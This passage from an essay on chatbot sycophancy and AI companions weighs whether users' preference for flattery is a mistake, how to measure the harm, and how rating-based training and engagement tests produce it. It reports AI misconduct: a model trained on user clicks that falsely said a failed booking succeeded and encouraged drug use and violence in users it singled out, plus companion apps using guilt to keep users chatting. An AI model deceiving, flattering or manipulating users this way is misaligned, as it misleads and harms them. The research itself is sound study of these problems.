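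The last mark matters only for people who plan one thing and do another. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. To test the writer for this present bias, a researcher could ask him on Sunday which assistant he wants after his next rejection, then ask again when the rejection comes. If he repeatedly plans on candour and then switches to flattery, he is probably present-biased, and his Sunday choice should be treated as his preference. If he picks flattery both times, this mark gives no reason to think his choice is a mistake.

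Choices in chatbot experiments fall well short of this standard. Participants actively chose a chatbot, but they did so after short conversations and without being told how the versions differed. A thumbs-up is also an active choice, but users usually give it too early to be well informed.

A choice with all four marks should stand even if a regulator would have chosen differently. Allcott and Sunstein say their framework doesn't support intervention when people have gathered the relevant information, thought about it and chosen, but interpret the evidence differently from the regulator. If the writer has seen the assistant praise his worst story and still wants to keep the assistant, he has accepted that he will progress more slowly.

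### Why not simply trust what people choose?

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015) summarises an exchange of articles in which Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley argued against Allcott and Sunstein. The subject was energy rules, but the objections apply just as well to chatbots. In Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?*, Mannix maintains that the only way to know people's preferences is to observe what they freely choose. An analyst who overrules those choices can measure benefits only by the analyst's own opinion.

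Writing on the GW Regulatory Studies Center's site, Mannix and Dudley also object that nothing is wrong with the market in Allcott and Sunstein's model until the government acts. The price reflects the true cost, and a tax or subsidy to offset some people's errors makes the price misleading, which leaves people who were not making an error worse off. For example, a $9 tax on the $10 companion app would cancel the $9 bias of the users described earlier. But an unbiased user who values the app at $15 would not pay $19, and would lose the $5 gain from buying it at $10.

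The analyst may also have left out something people value. Brookings cites a study of manufacturing plants that rejected about half of the energy-saving projects engineers recommended, because the engineers had not counted all the costs and risks. A researcher who scores only the quality of the writer's stories could make the same error, since the writer might have stopped writing without the praise.

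Mannix compares the presumption that people are rational to the presumption of innocence. Courts presume innocence even though some defendants are guilty, because a government that presumed guilt would be tyrannical.

This comparison is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever alleges a mistake. But courts convict people when the evidence is strong enough, and Allcott and Sunstein's evidence comes from people's own choices. If the writer chooses candour on Sunday and flattery on Monday, the principle of respecting his choices doesn't determine which one to respect. Allcott and Sunstein also accept that a uniform tax or subsidy is too strong for unbiased people. This is one reason they favour measures that mainly affect people making an error, such as clear information or contracts people can use to bind themselves.

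The objection is also weaker when a company, rather than a government, is deciding how its chatbot should behave, because Mannix's main worry is the use of force against citizens. A company has to give its chatbot some manner, and what users say they want will depend partly on what they are used to. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make a similar point about a cafeteria manager, who has to put something at the front even though people tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently.

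### People's own ways of managing themselves

In *Against the New Paternalism*, Whitman (2006) accepts for the sake of argument that a person contains a present self who wants pleasure now and a future self who suffers for it. He then applies the economist Ronald Coase's work on pollution and noise. Restricting flights to protect an airport's neighbours from noise harms the airport and its passengers. In the same way, stopping someone from chatting with an AI companion tonight protects their future self but harms their present self. Some people, such as misers and workaholics, make the opposite mistake and favour their future selves too much.

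Whitman concludes that inconsistency alone doesn't show which of a person's conflicting preferences to favour. Someone who prefers a later $110 to an earlier $100 when both are far off, but switches to the $100 when it is close, could become consistent by always choosing either one. Allcott and Sunstein's fourth mark favours the long-run choice, so it needs a further argument.

People also bargain with themselves. They adopt firm rules ("no chatbot after eleven") because they expect one exception to lead to another. They set aside times and budgets for indulgence, which lets them enjoy it without guilt, and they reward themselves for holding back. When these methods fail, they can tell friends about a resolution or join a group such as Weight Watchers.

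An outside remedy can upset such bargains between a person's present and future selves. Whitman's example is a snack, but the same reasoning applies to a chat with a companion. Suppose an evening's chat is worth $5 to the present self and costs the future self $4. The chat happens, because the future self would give up at most $4 to prevent it. If the present self must pay a tax of $1.50 to chat, the chat is worth only $3.50 to them. A reward of $4 is then enough to prevent it, and the person misses a chat that was worth more than it cost.

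Whitman concedes that the case for a tax is stronger when people find it hard to enforce these bargains, at least if the present self can't pay the tax by borrowing. Some companion apps make enforcement harder. Someone with a rule about bedtime has to keep it when saying goodbye, and that is when several of the apps De Freitas and colleagues tested used guilt or curiosity to keep people talking. Some of the Reddit users who called their own use addictive had tried to cut down and failed, though we can't tell from their posts how many other people set themselves a rule and kept it.

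Bargaining also requires the person to know about the harm. The woman with the weak plan for a shop had no reason to limit her use of ChatGPT, because she thought its praise was sincere. Whitman's argument is therefore much stronger for companion apps that people know they overuse than for flattery they believe.

Users often make the same judgement when they plan ahead as when they look back, but this isn't quite a fair reason to favour that judgement over what they choose during the chat, because they aren't enjoying the chat at either of those times. Coase's test was to avoid the more serious harm. By that test, the long-run choice should prevail when the harm is large and outlasts the pleasure, as with the loss of a friend. The case for it is weaker when the harm is an hour's lost sleep.

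### Can anyone know what a person really prefers?

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a true preference to discover. They argue that economists who try to correct people's choices imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. These economists remove the errors and treat what is left as what the person really wants. But no psychological theory explains where the inner agent's preferences come from.

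In one of their examples, an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this which price is wrong. The writer might demand a lot to give up his flattering assistant, yet pay little to get it if he had started with the candid one.

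They also imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is more prominent. If Joe had perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, but the same feelings, he would know exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how it would affect his health. But he may have no way to calculate how much enjoyment is worth how much health, so he could still take whatever is at the front without making an error in reasoning. His choices would then still vary with the display, even though there would be no errors left to correct.

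Choices made in advance can also depend on how a person feels when choosing. Infante and colleagues describe a study in which workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. The writer's choice on Sunday may reflect his mood that day as much as his choice on the night of the rejection reflects his disappointment.

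Defenders of the approach reply that they can identify some mistakes without imagining an inner agent. If someone cares about their health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets every binge afterwards, the binges conflict with their other attitudes, and that is enough to call them mistakes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that people make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, because everyone prefers the lower bill.

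The shop owner's case is like the electricity bill, because she wanted a profitable business and flattery led her away from that goal. Choosing between a companion and a demanding friend is more like choosing between cake and fruit. Bernheim and Rangel's method allows for this, since it can leave two options unranked. An analyst who uses it honestly will have to leave options unranked fairly often with companionship.

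### Signs of regret in real conversations

Regret is some of the most direct evidence of a mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for it in 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot site. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

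To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of people. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. When checked against human ratings, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

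| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation, often of the user's ideas about what someone else was thinking. The most common way of distorting actions was writing complete messages for users to send.

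In its account of the study, Anthropic stresses that users asked for this help, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and usually accepted the answers. These were active choices in Allcott and Sunstein's terms, but some users came to regret them. After sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, some wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, still held them and expressed no regret.

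Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but above average where people had adopted false beliefs.

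The ratings come from different conversations, so they don't show that people liked the advice at first and disliked it once they saw the results. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the model treated regret as one sign of a harmful action, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they show that someone can be harmed and remain satisfied. A lack of regret is therefore weak evidence of a preference unless the person knows the facts.

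Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual harm are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to complain about its advice. But the rate of mistakes could be lower than the rate of potential harm. Asking for a ready-made message is not a mistake if the message says what the sender wants to say, and the researchers accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential for harm and signs of harm were both generally more common when users were more vulnerable. Bernheim and Rangel's method would treat many choices made in a crisis as suspect, because distress can impair people's ability to take in information. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm also became more common over the year, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the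 users or the people who chose to give ratings had changed.

They also used 360 artificial conversations, designed to invite disempowering answers, to test a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people prefer. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to make the problem worse, but it didn't correct it either.

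### When use changes what people want

Imagine a woman who starts using a companion app to fill quiet evenings, hoping to make more friends. A year later she prefers the companion, has stopped looking for friends, and says she is happy. Her choice today may have all four marks, but it would have dismayed her when she installed the app.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that this problem is unavoidable, because people partly form their preferences by acting and by using tools. Choosing something can make people value it more, especially if they had no strong preference before. People also have several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values, which can conflict. A company that trains a chatbot to satisfy "the user's preferences" must therefore decide which layer to satisfy, and at what time.

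Carroll and colleagues show that common training methods already make this decision implicitly, by favouring a person's preferences at one time over another. Learning from people's past behaviour favours their earlier preferences. Learning from ratings given after a conversation favours their later preferences, which the conversation may have influenced. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement favour whatever people want at the moment.

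One cautious rule is to allow only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. Suppose the earlier woman thinks that a year with the companion leaves her $600 worse off, and the later woman thinks it leaves her $400 better off. The rule forbids the companion because the earlier woman objects. But it would also forbid many ordinary influences, such as a good teacher who gives a pupil new ambitions. Doing nothing always passes, so an AI that followed the rule would tend to do nothing.

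Kanwal and Tran instead propose several limits. One is that the person should endorse the outcome at the end. On its own, this would reward an AI companion for changing its user so much that the user no longer objected. They therefore add a limit on influence, which compares the person's preferences with what those preferences would have been under some baseline, such as a different assistant.

Suppose people rate their wish to spend Saturday with friends out of 100. The average stays at 70 for three months with a candid assistant, but is 68, then 64, then 58 with a companion. The monthly gaps are 2, 6 and 12, or 20 in total. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the total and the gap at any one time. A cap of 25 on the total would allow this companion, but a cap of 10 on each gap would stop it in the third month. They describe the second cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it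 limits only the size of the gap. They don't say how high either cap should be, and they haven't tested the scheme on real users.

Their proposal that an AI should not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences is easier to apply. If the woman avoids friends because she now expects them to be hard work, as people did after talking with a sycophantic AI, she can test that belief by meeting a friend. If her preference disappears once she corrects the belief, it was a mistake. A few weeks without the app can also help show whether her preference lasts, though she could miss the companion out of either affection or habit.

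If the new preference doesn't depend on a false belief and survives the break, the user's earlier and later selves disagree, and further measurement won't settle which is right. Taking the companion away from the later self would be hard to justify. But before people start, the company can tell them that the app may change what they want and ask how much change they would accept. It can't wait a year to ask, because only the earlier self can answer that question.

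### Children

Infante and colleagues contrast correcting an adult's mistake with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate is delicious and the child can't yet understand the reasons against eating it. The parent judges what is good for the child. Allcott and Sunstein's four marks are therefore the wrong test for young children, who can't make a well-informed choice about an AI companion however carefully someone explains it. The adults responsible for a child should instead judge whether the companion harms the child's sleep, learning or friendships, and count the child's enjoyment as a benefit.

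Much of the case against overruling adults also fails for children. A young child can't be expected to make the bargains between present and future selves that Whitman describes, and few people object to a parent setting a bedtime. Sharma and colleagues note that children appropriately defer to their parents. But a child who defers to a companion app in the same way is trusting a product whose maker may profit from longer conversations.

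Teenagers fall between children and adults. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and social approval, which a flattering AI companion supplies. Some teenagers on Reddit grieved for companions they knew were artificial, so knowing the facts may protect teenagers less than it protects adults. A 16-year-old's considered choice still deserves some weight, and more when the possible harm is smaller and easier to reverse.

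Changed preferences need a different comparison too. A child's wishes are supposed to change, so a ten-year-old's preferences are a poor standard for judging what the same person wants at fifteen. A better comparison is between children who use an AI companion and similar children who don't. For an AI tutor, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline.

### Weighing the evidence for adults

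Anyone who claims that an adult user's choice is a mistake should have to show that it is, and should expect the answer to vary between users and between uses. The writer, for example, may reasonably want flattery about his stories and candour about his pension. No single check in the table is decisive, but if a user chooses differently once they have the facts, that is stronger evidence of a mistake than any average effect in a trial.

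| Check | Points to a mistake | Points to a taste | If the evidence is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the user that the assistant praises good and bad work alike | The user switches to candour | The user keeps the flattery | Ask separately about each use, such as hobbies and money |
| Let the user try both versions and list the gains and losses | The user discovers a cost they had overlooked | The user names the cost and accepts it | Extend the trial until the user has seen some results of the advice |
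| Ask the user to pick a version, with no default | The user had flattery only because it was the default | The user picks flattery | Keep both versions and let each user pick |
| Ask in advance, then again at the moment of use | The user keeps planning on candour and giving in | The plan and the action agree | Offer an optional limit and see who wants it |
| Ask again once the results are known | The user regrets relying on the advice | The user knows the results and would do the same again | Check for bad luck, and for false beliefs that could prevent regret |
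| Compare what the user wants before and after months of use | The change rests on a false belief | The change survives correct information and a break | Leave current users free to choose, and ask new ones beforehand how much change they would accept |

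## Estimating how large the harm is

Evidence that users are making a mistake doesn't show how much the mistake harms them. Anyone choosing a remedy needs an estimate of that harm, preferably in money, because remedies also have drawbacks, such as lost enjoyment for people who weren't making a mistake. The estimate starts from the bias, *b*, which is the gap between decision value and true value.

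### Three ways to measure bias

Allcott and Sunstein describe three methods, the first of which compares how people respond to a product's price with how they respond to its other costs. An extra $1 should deter buyers equally whether it is in the price or the shipping charge. In research they cite, shoppers bought less when sellers moved some of the shipping charge into the base price, which suggests that the shoppers had given too little attention to shipping.

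Suppose a companion app charges for a subscription and for extras such as voice messages. A $1 rise in the subscription price drives away 40 users in 1,000, but a $1 rise in what a typical user spends on extras drives away only 10. Users are then taking into account about a quarter of the cost of the extras when they decide whether to keep the app. This comparison works best for costs in dollars, so it is hard to apply to harms such as a neglected friendship.

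The second method removes the bias and measures how demand changes. Researchers give a randomly chosen group clear information, or a tool for self-control, and compare the group's choices with everyone else's. They then work out the price change that would have had the same effect. If the information reduces sales as much as a $3 price rise would, the bias was about $3 among people who were close to not buying. It is hard to find something that removes the bias and does nothing else, because information can also persuade.

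The third method compares people's beliefs with the facts. Suppose the woman with the weak plan thinks her shop has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, when only 40 per cent of similar shops do. She would lose $30,000 if it failed, so she underestimates her expected loss by (0.7 − 0.4) × $30,000 = $9,000. This method can't detect the mistake of someone who knows the facts but gives in to temptation.

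### The social media experiment

The best precedent for chatbots is an experiment on social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The average was 153 minutes a day.

A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39 per cent. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because using the apps less during the payment period made people use them less later. Habit is not harmful in itself, since people also form habits they are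 glad of.

To measure self-control, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Any change took effect the next day, so people had to choose their limits in advance. Some could override a limit immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some couldn't override it at all. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent set limits below their earlier use on at least some days, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the final weeks. Social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. About half the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

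The researchers also measured what the limits were worth to people. Participants made a series of choices between keeping the tool for three more weeks and giving it up for various sums of money. A few, picked at random, received one of their choices, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. On average, people would turn down $4.20 to keep the tool. About 58 per cent would turn down some money, and 20 per cent would turn down more than $10.

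Participants mostly knew about their problem. The control group's predictions of its future use were too low by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent.

### From minutes to dollars

Allcott and colleagues combined these results to estimate the bias on each hour of use, and then the loss:

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 0.93 hours. Cutting a full hour a day would therefore take about $2.50 ÷ 0.93 = $2.68 an hour, if demand follows a straight line.
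2. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, or 0.405 hours. A payment of 0.405 × $2.68 = $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect, so an hour of social media seemed worth $1.09 more at the moment of use than it did in advance.
3. The loss is close to zero on the first excess minute, which is nearly worth having, and rises to $1.09 an hour on the last. The average is half of $1.09, so the daily loss is 0.405 × $1.09 ÷ 2 = $0.22.
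4. Over three weeks, the loss is 21 × $0.22 = $4.62 per person.
5. A year has 52 ÷ 3 periods of three weeks, so the yearly loss is about $80 per person. Multiplied by 254 million American social media users, it comes to $20.3 billion.

The last figure comes from the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), which assumes that the country's users resemble people who answered an advert in 2020, early in the pandemic. The estimate also favours what people want in advance over what they want at the time, a choice Whitman would dispute.

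The $4.62 is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits. The two should be close if the limits prevent the overuse and people know what it costs them. However, willingness to pay is an unreliable check. *Too much commitment?* (Ek and Samahita, 2023) reports an experiment with a tedious task and tempting YouTube videos. A significant share of people valued a tool for removing the videos at more than the temptation actually cost them. People who don't notice their own overuse pay too little.

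### How much overuse, and whose

The researchers' best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This is about twice the reduction they observed, 24.3 minutes a day, because they added the long-run effect of habit. In their model, an extra minute a day during one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next period and 0.10 in the one after. These additions eventually total about 0.49 minutes, and each strengthens the habit further. The full effect of one minute is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes, which turns 24.3 minutes into roughly 48.

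The 16 per cent reduction was observed directly, while the 31 per cent estimate depends on the model. The model predicts that limits should reduce use by more as the habit weakens, but in the experiment their effect shrank slightly. People may have become less motivated to keep to their limits.

According to the brief, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

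The $4.62 estimate is based on the 24.3 minutes and leaves out the growth of the habit. Using 48 minutes would roughly double the estimate. But Allcott and colleagues say they can't do a full welfare analysis because they don't know how months of lower use would affect people, who might gain peace of mind or miss their friends online.

A product can be valuable even if people overuse it heavily. The brief cites estimates that a single social media platform gives its American users benefits worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year, after subtracting anything they pay. The $20.3 billion lost to overuse across all platforms is less than half of the lowest estimate for one. But the brief also cites research in which the total benefit is negative once harm to non-users is included. People who leave a platform may miss out on what their friends are doing there, so some stay on platforms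 they wish didn't exist.

### What chatbot studies have measured

No published chatbot experiment appears to have paid users for each hour they cut, or offered them time limits and measured how much they value the limits. The trial that paid people $40 a week to give up AI altogether measured loneliness and social contact, and because it offered only one rate, it can't show how use changes with price.

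There is a little evidence about habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives figures for the trial in which word games proved more habit-forming than a companion. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people had used the companion again and six were still using it, while 40 of 65 had kept playing the word games. The habit therefore seems weak in people who didn't seek out a companion. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who felt sadder about losing their AI were more interested in having an AI companion later, and this link was stronger with a friendly AI. This is consistent with a self-reinforcing habit, but people who like companions might score higher on both questions.

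Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these experiments, because a score for dependence doesn't translate into hours or dollars. Existing scales also may not measure dependence well. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that the scales did not match how dependent young adults said they were on AI.

However, economists have estimated the benefits of chatbots. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. The average user would need $124.50, but half would accept about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026.

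The offers were hypothetical, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their total leaves out "digital addiction". People's answers also reflect decision value, so a user's mistake can be counted as a benefit. The first user of the companion app described earlier pays $10 a month for something that seems worth $14 but is really worth $5. The survey would record a benefit of $4 a month for this user, who loses $5 a month.

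A similar problem affects estimates of what people would pay for a more agreeable chatbot. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four AI models, then asked the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. Extra training on human ratings had made two of the models more sycophantic and relationship-seeking. Hypothetical bids for these two were $0.33 and $0.43 a week higher than for the original model.

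Sycophancy explains only part of the difference. The extra training also made answers longer and more specific, and specificity accounts for about twice as much of the two models' higher ratings as sycophancy does. People bid before seeing the results of any advice, so their bids measure decision value.

### A matching study for a companion app

Researchers could copy most of the social media experiment. They would recruit 2,000 regular users of a companion app, record their use for three weeks, and then randomly assign some to be paid for cutting down and some to get a tool for setting limits. They would follow everyone for at least three months after the payments ended. They should also record time on other chatbots and devices, because someone who reaches a limit on one companion can open another.

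To measure the harm from the companion's behaviour rather than from the app as a whole, the study would also need to give half of the users in each group a companion that simulates less emotion and says goodbye politely. The other half would get the usual companion. If limits reduced use by 15 hours a month with the usual companion and by 5 hours with the plainer one, relationship-seeking behaviour would account for 10 of the 15 excess hours.

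The result will depend on how the researchers introduce the limits. Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. Acland and Chow studied players of an online game who were only offered limits, and about 25 per cent used them. The offer made sessions 2.8 per cent shorter and 6.1 per cent less frequent, but people kept playing for 5.5 per cent more weeks. A companion study should therefore try both approaches and run long enough to see whether users who can limit their use keep the app for longer.

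Suppose the average user spends 60 hours a month with the usual companion. Paying users $2 for each hour they cut reduces this by 30 hours, so if demand is linear, each $1 changes use by 15 hours. Limits also reduce use by 15 hours, the same as a payment of $1 an hour, so the bias is $1 an hour.

An hour's value here is relative to whatever else the user would do with the time. At 45 hours a month, another hour has a true value of zero but still seems worth $1, so the user continues. At 60 hours, another hour seems worth nothing, so the user stops, though its true value is by then −$1. The gap between decision value and true value is $1 throughout, but the loss per hour rises from zero to $1 over the 15 excess hours, averaging 50 cents. The total loss is 15 × $0.50 = $7.50 a month.

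The same demand curve gives a rough value for the rest of the user's time with the companion. If each 15 hours lowers the value of an hour by $1, and the true value reaches zero at 45 hours, the first hour is worth $3. The first 45 hours are then worth 45 × $3 ÷ 2 = $67.50. After subtracting the $7.50 and a $10 subscription, the user is $50 a month better off with the companion than without it. This estimate is less certain than the $7.50, because the payments only reduced use to 30 hours and the demand curve may not be straight below that.

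Calculating the harm from the average bias can also understate it. Suppose half of the users have no bias and the other half have a bias of $2 an hour. Average overuse is still 15 hours, but the biased users each overuse the companion by 30 hours and lose 30 × $2 ÷ 2 = $30. The average loss across all users is then $15, twice the earlier figure. Doubling a person's bias doubles both their excess hours and their average loss per excess hour, so it quadruples their total loss. The $4.62 estimate for social media is probably too low because it is calculated as if everyone had the average bias.

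### Measuring harm from flattery

Counting excess hours would miss most of the harm from flattery. The woman with the weak plan might lose $30,000 after ten minutes with ChatGPT. She has no excess hours to cut, so she would see no reason to pay for a time limit. Candid advice might take longer, since she would probably argue with it. The harm comes from the quality of the advice, so an experiment has to measure how much more people would pay for one kind of advice than another, and how this changes once they know how the advice turned out.

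Participants could use two versions of the same AI model, one flattering and one candid, for decisions whose results arrive within a week. They might price second-hand goods or choose which of two adverts to run, and keep some of the money they make. The researchers would randomly assign one version to each decision. Both versions would have an equally warm tone, so that people who prefer the flattering one aren't just avoiding rudeness.

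After trying both versions, participants would bid real money for the one they prefer, once for a decision they are about to make and once for a decision next week. They would bid again after seeing how their earlier decisions turned out. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) used a form of bidding that would suit this study in the second round of its experiment. People named the most they would pay to use an AI tool on a task with a $0.50 reward, and a computer drew a random price. Anyone who had bid at least that much paid the random price rather than their bid, so people had no reason to bid more or less than the tool was worth to them.

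The table shows one participant's possible bids for the flattering version. A negative number is a bid for the candid version instead.

| When the participant bids | For a decision today | For a decision next week |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the results | +$3 | +$2 |
| After seeing the results | −$3 | −$4 |

The bid for next week, made after seeing the results, is the best measure of true value, because the participant knows how the advice turned out and isn't about to enjoy the praise. The first bid for today, made without the results, is the decision value. The bias is the decision value minus the true value, or $3 − (−$4) = $7. Of this, $6 comes from not knowing how the advice would turn out and $1 from the appeal of immediate praise. If both versions cost the same, this participant would choose flattery and lose $4 on each decision.

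This calculation counts the pleasure of flattery as a benefit. The participant would pay $2 for the praise if the advice were equally good, but the advice turns out to be $6 worse, so the net loss is $4. Someone who still bids for the flattering version after seeing the results knowingly prefers it, and the researchers should record no loss for that person.

A single bad result could be bad luck, so participants should see the average results for each version as well as their own. A control group should bid twice without seeing any results, because the appeal of flattery may fade with time anyway. The researchers can compare the change in bids with the money that flattery cost people. If flattery reduced earnings by $6 but bids fell by only $2, participants probably blamed something other than the advice.

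Existing studies use only parts of this design. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, had people choose a chatbot for later use right after each decision, before they could learn from the decision's outcome. People's slight dislike of extra sycophancy is therefore evidence about decision value, and they might have disliked it more if they had seen how it harmed them.

Like the month-long companion trial, this experiment would miss rare but ruinous losses. Suppose one user in 1,000 each year asks about a plan as weak as the shop owner's, and flattery leads 30 per cent of them to lose $30,000 they would otherwise have kept. The average loss is 0.001 × 0.3 × $30,000 = $9 per user a year, but the total for 100 million users is $900 million a year. To measure such losses, researchers would have to recruit people who are about to make large decisions, such as applicants for business loans, and use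 chat logs to estimate how often users ask about such decisions.

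## How companies come to supply the behaviour and how they can stop

A company can end up selling a flattering chatbot without anyone deciding that it should be one. The company trains the chatbot on people's approval, releases the version people use most, and sets targets for how many users return. These are ordinary business practices, but they all favour decision value, even where true value is lower.

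### From a rating to a disposition

Ratings enter training through the reward model, the program that predicts how highly a person would rate a reply. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from a public collection of human preferences. They had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

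In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied the same collection and two others, and checked whether agreeing with the user was justified. In the original collection, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on pairs of replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from five countries.

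Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. How much flattery a model learns from ratings therefore depends on who the raters are and what they are rating.

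Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person believes any mistake in the question. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on ratings.) They haven't tested this, but a ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is rating the answer to their own question.

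Shapira and colleagues also show how a weak preference among raters can become a strong disposition in the model. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the training.

Suppose that before this training a model endorses a certain mistake in 20 per cent of its replies, so the odds of endorsement are 0.25. Raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 60 per cent of the time. A standard reward model turns this preference into a reward gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405. If all endorsements earn the same reward, and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.5 to the power of β. The model then endorses the mistake 27 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 56 per cent of the time if β is 4, although the raters' preference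 is the same in both cases.

Stronger training would make the model more candid if raters preferred corrections to agreement. To see which preference is more common, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

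Training a model directly on users' clicks can teach it worse behaviour than agreeing with them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and met an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who wanted encouragement.

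The model learned to give harmful encouragement even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded it. It identified those users from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Real users seldom describe themselves as gullible, so the experiment shows that such targeting is possible, not that it is common. But a company that looked only at average ratings would probably miss it.

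### Choosing the version people use most

Companies often A/B test a new version before releasing it. They give it to a random sample of users and compare those users with people who still have the old one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such tests to improve the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to help select training examples.

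Meta tested eight new versions on the public for seven days each between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

Some of this gain may come from better conversation, since the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent over the whole project. But engagement would also rise if a character learned to make it harder for users to leave. A seven-day test probably also favours friendliness, which lost more than half of its advantage over coldness in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

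### GPT-4o from its update to its retirement

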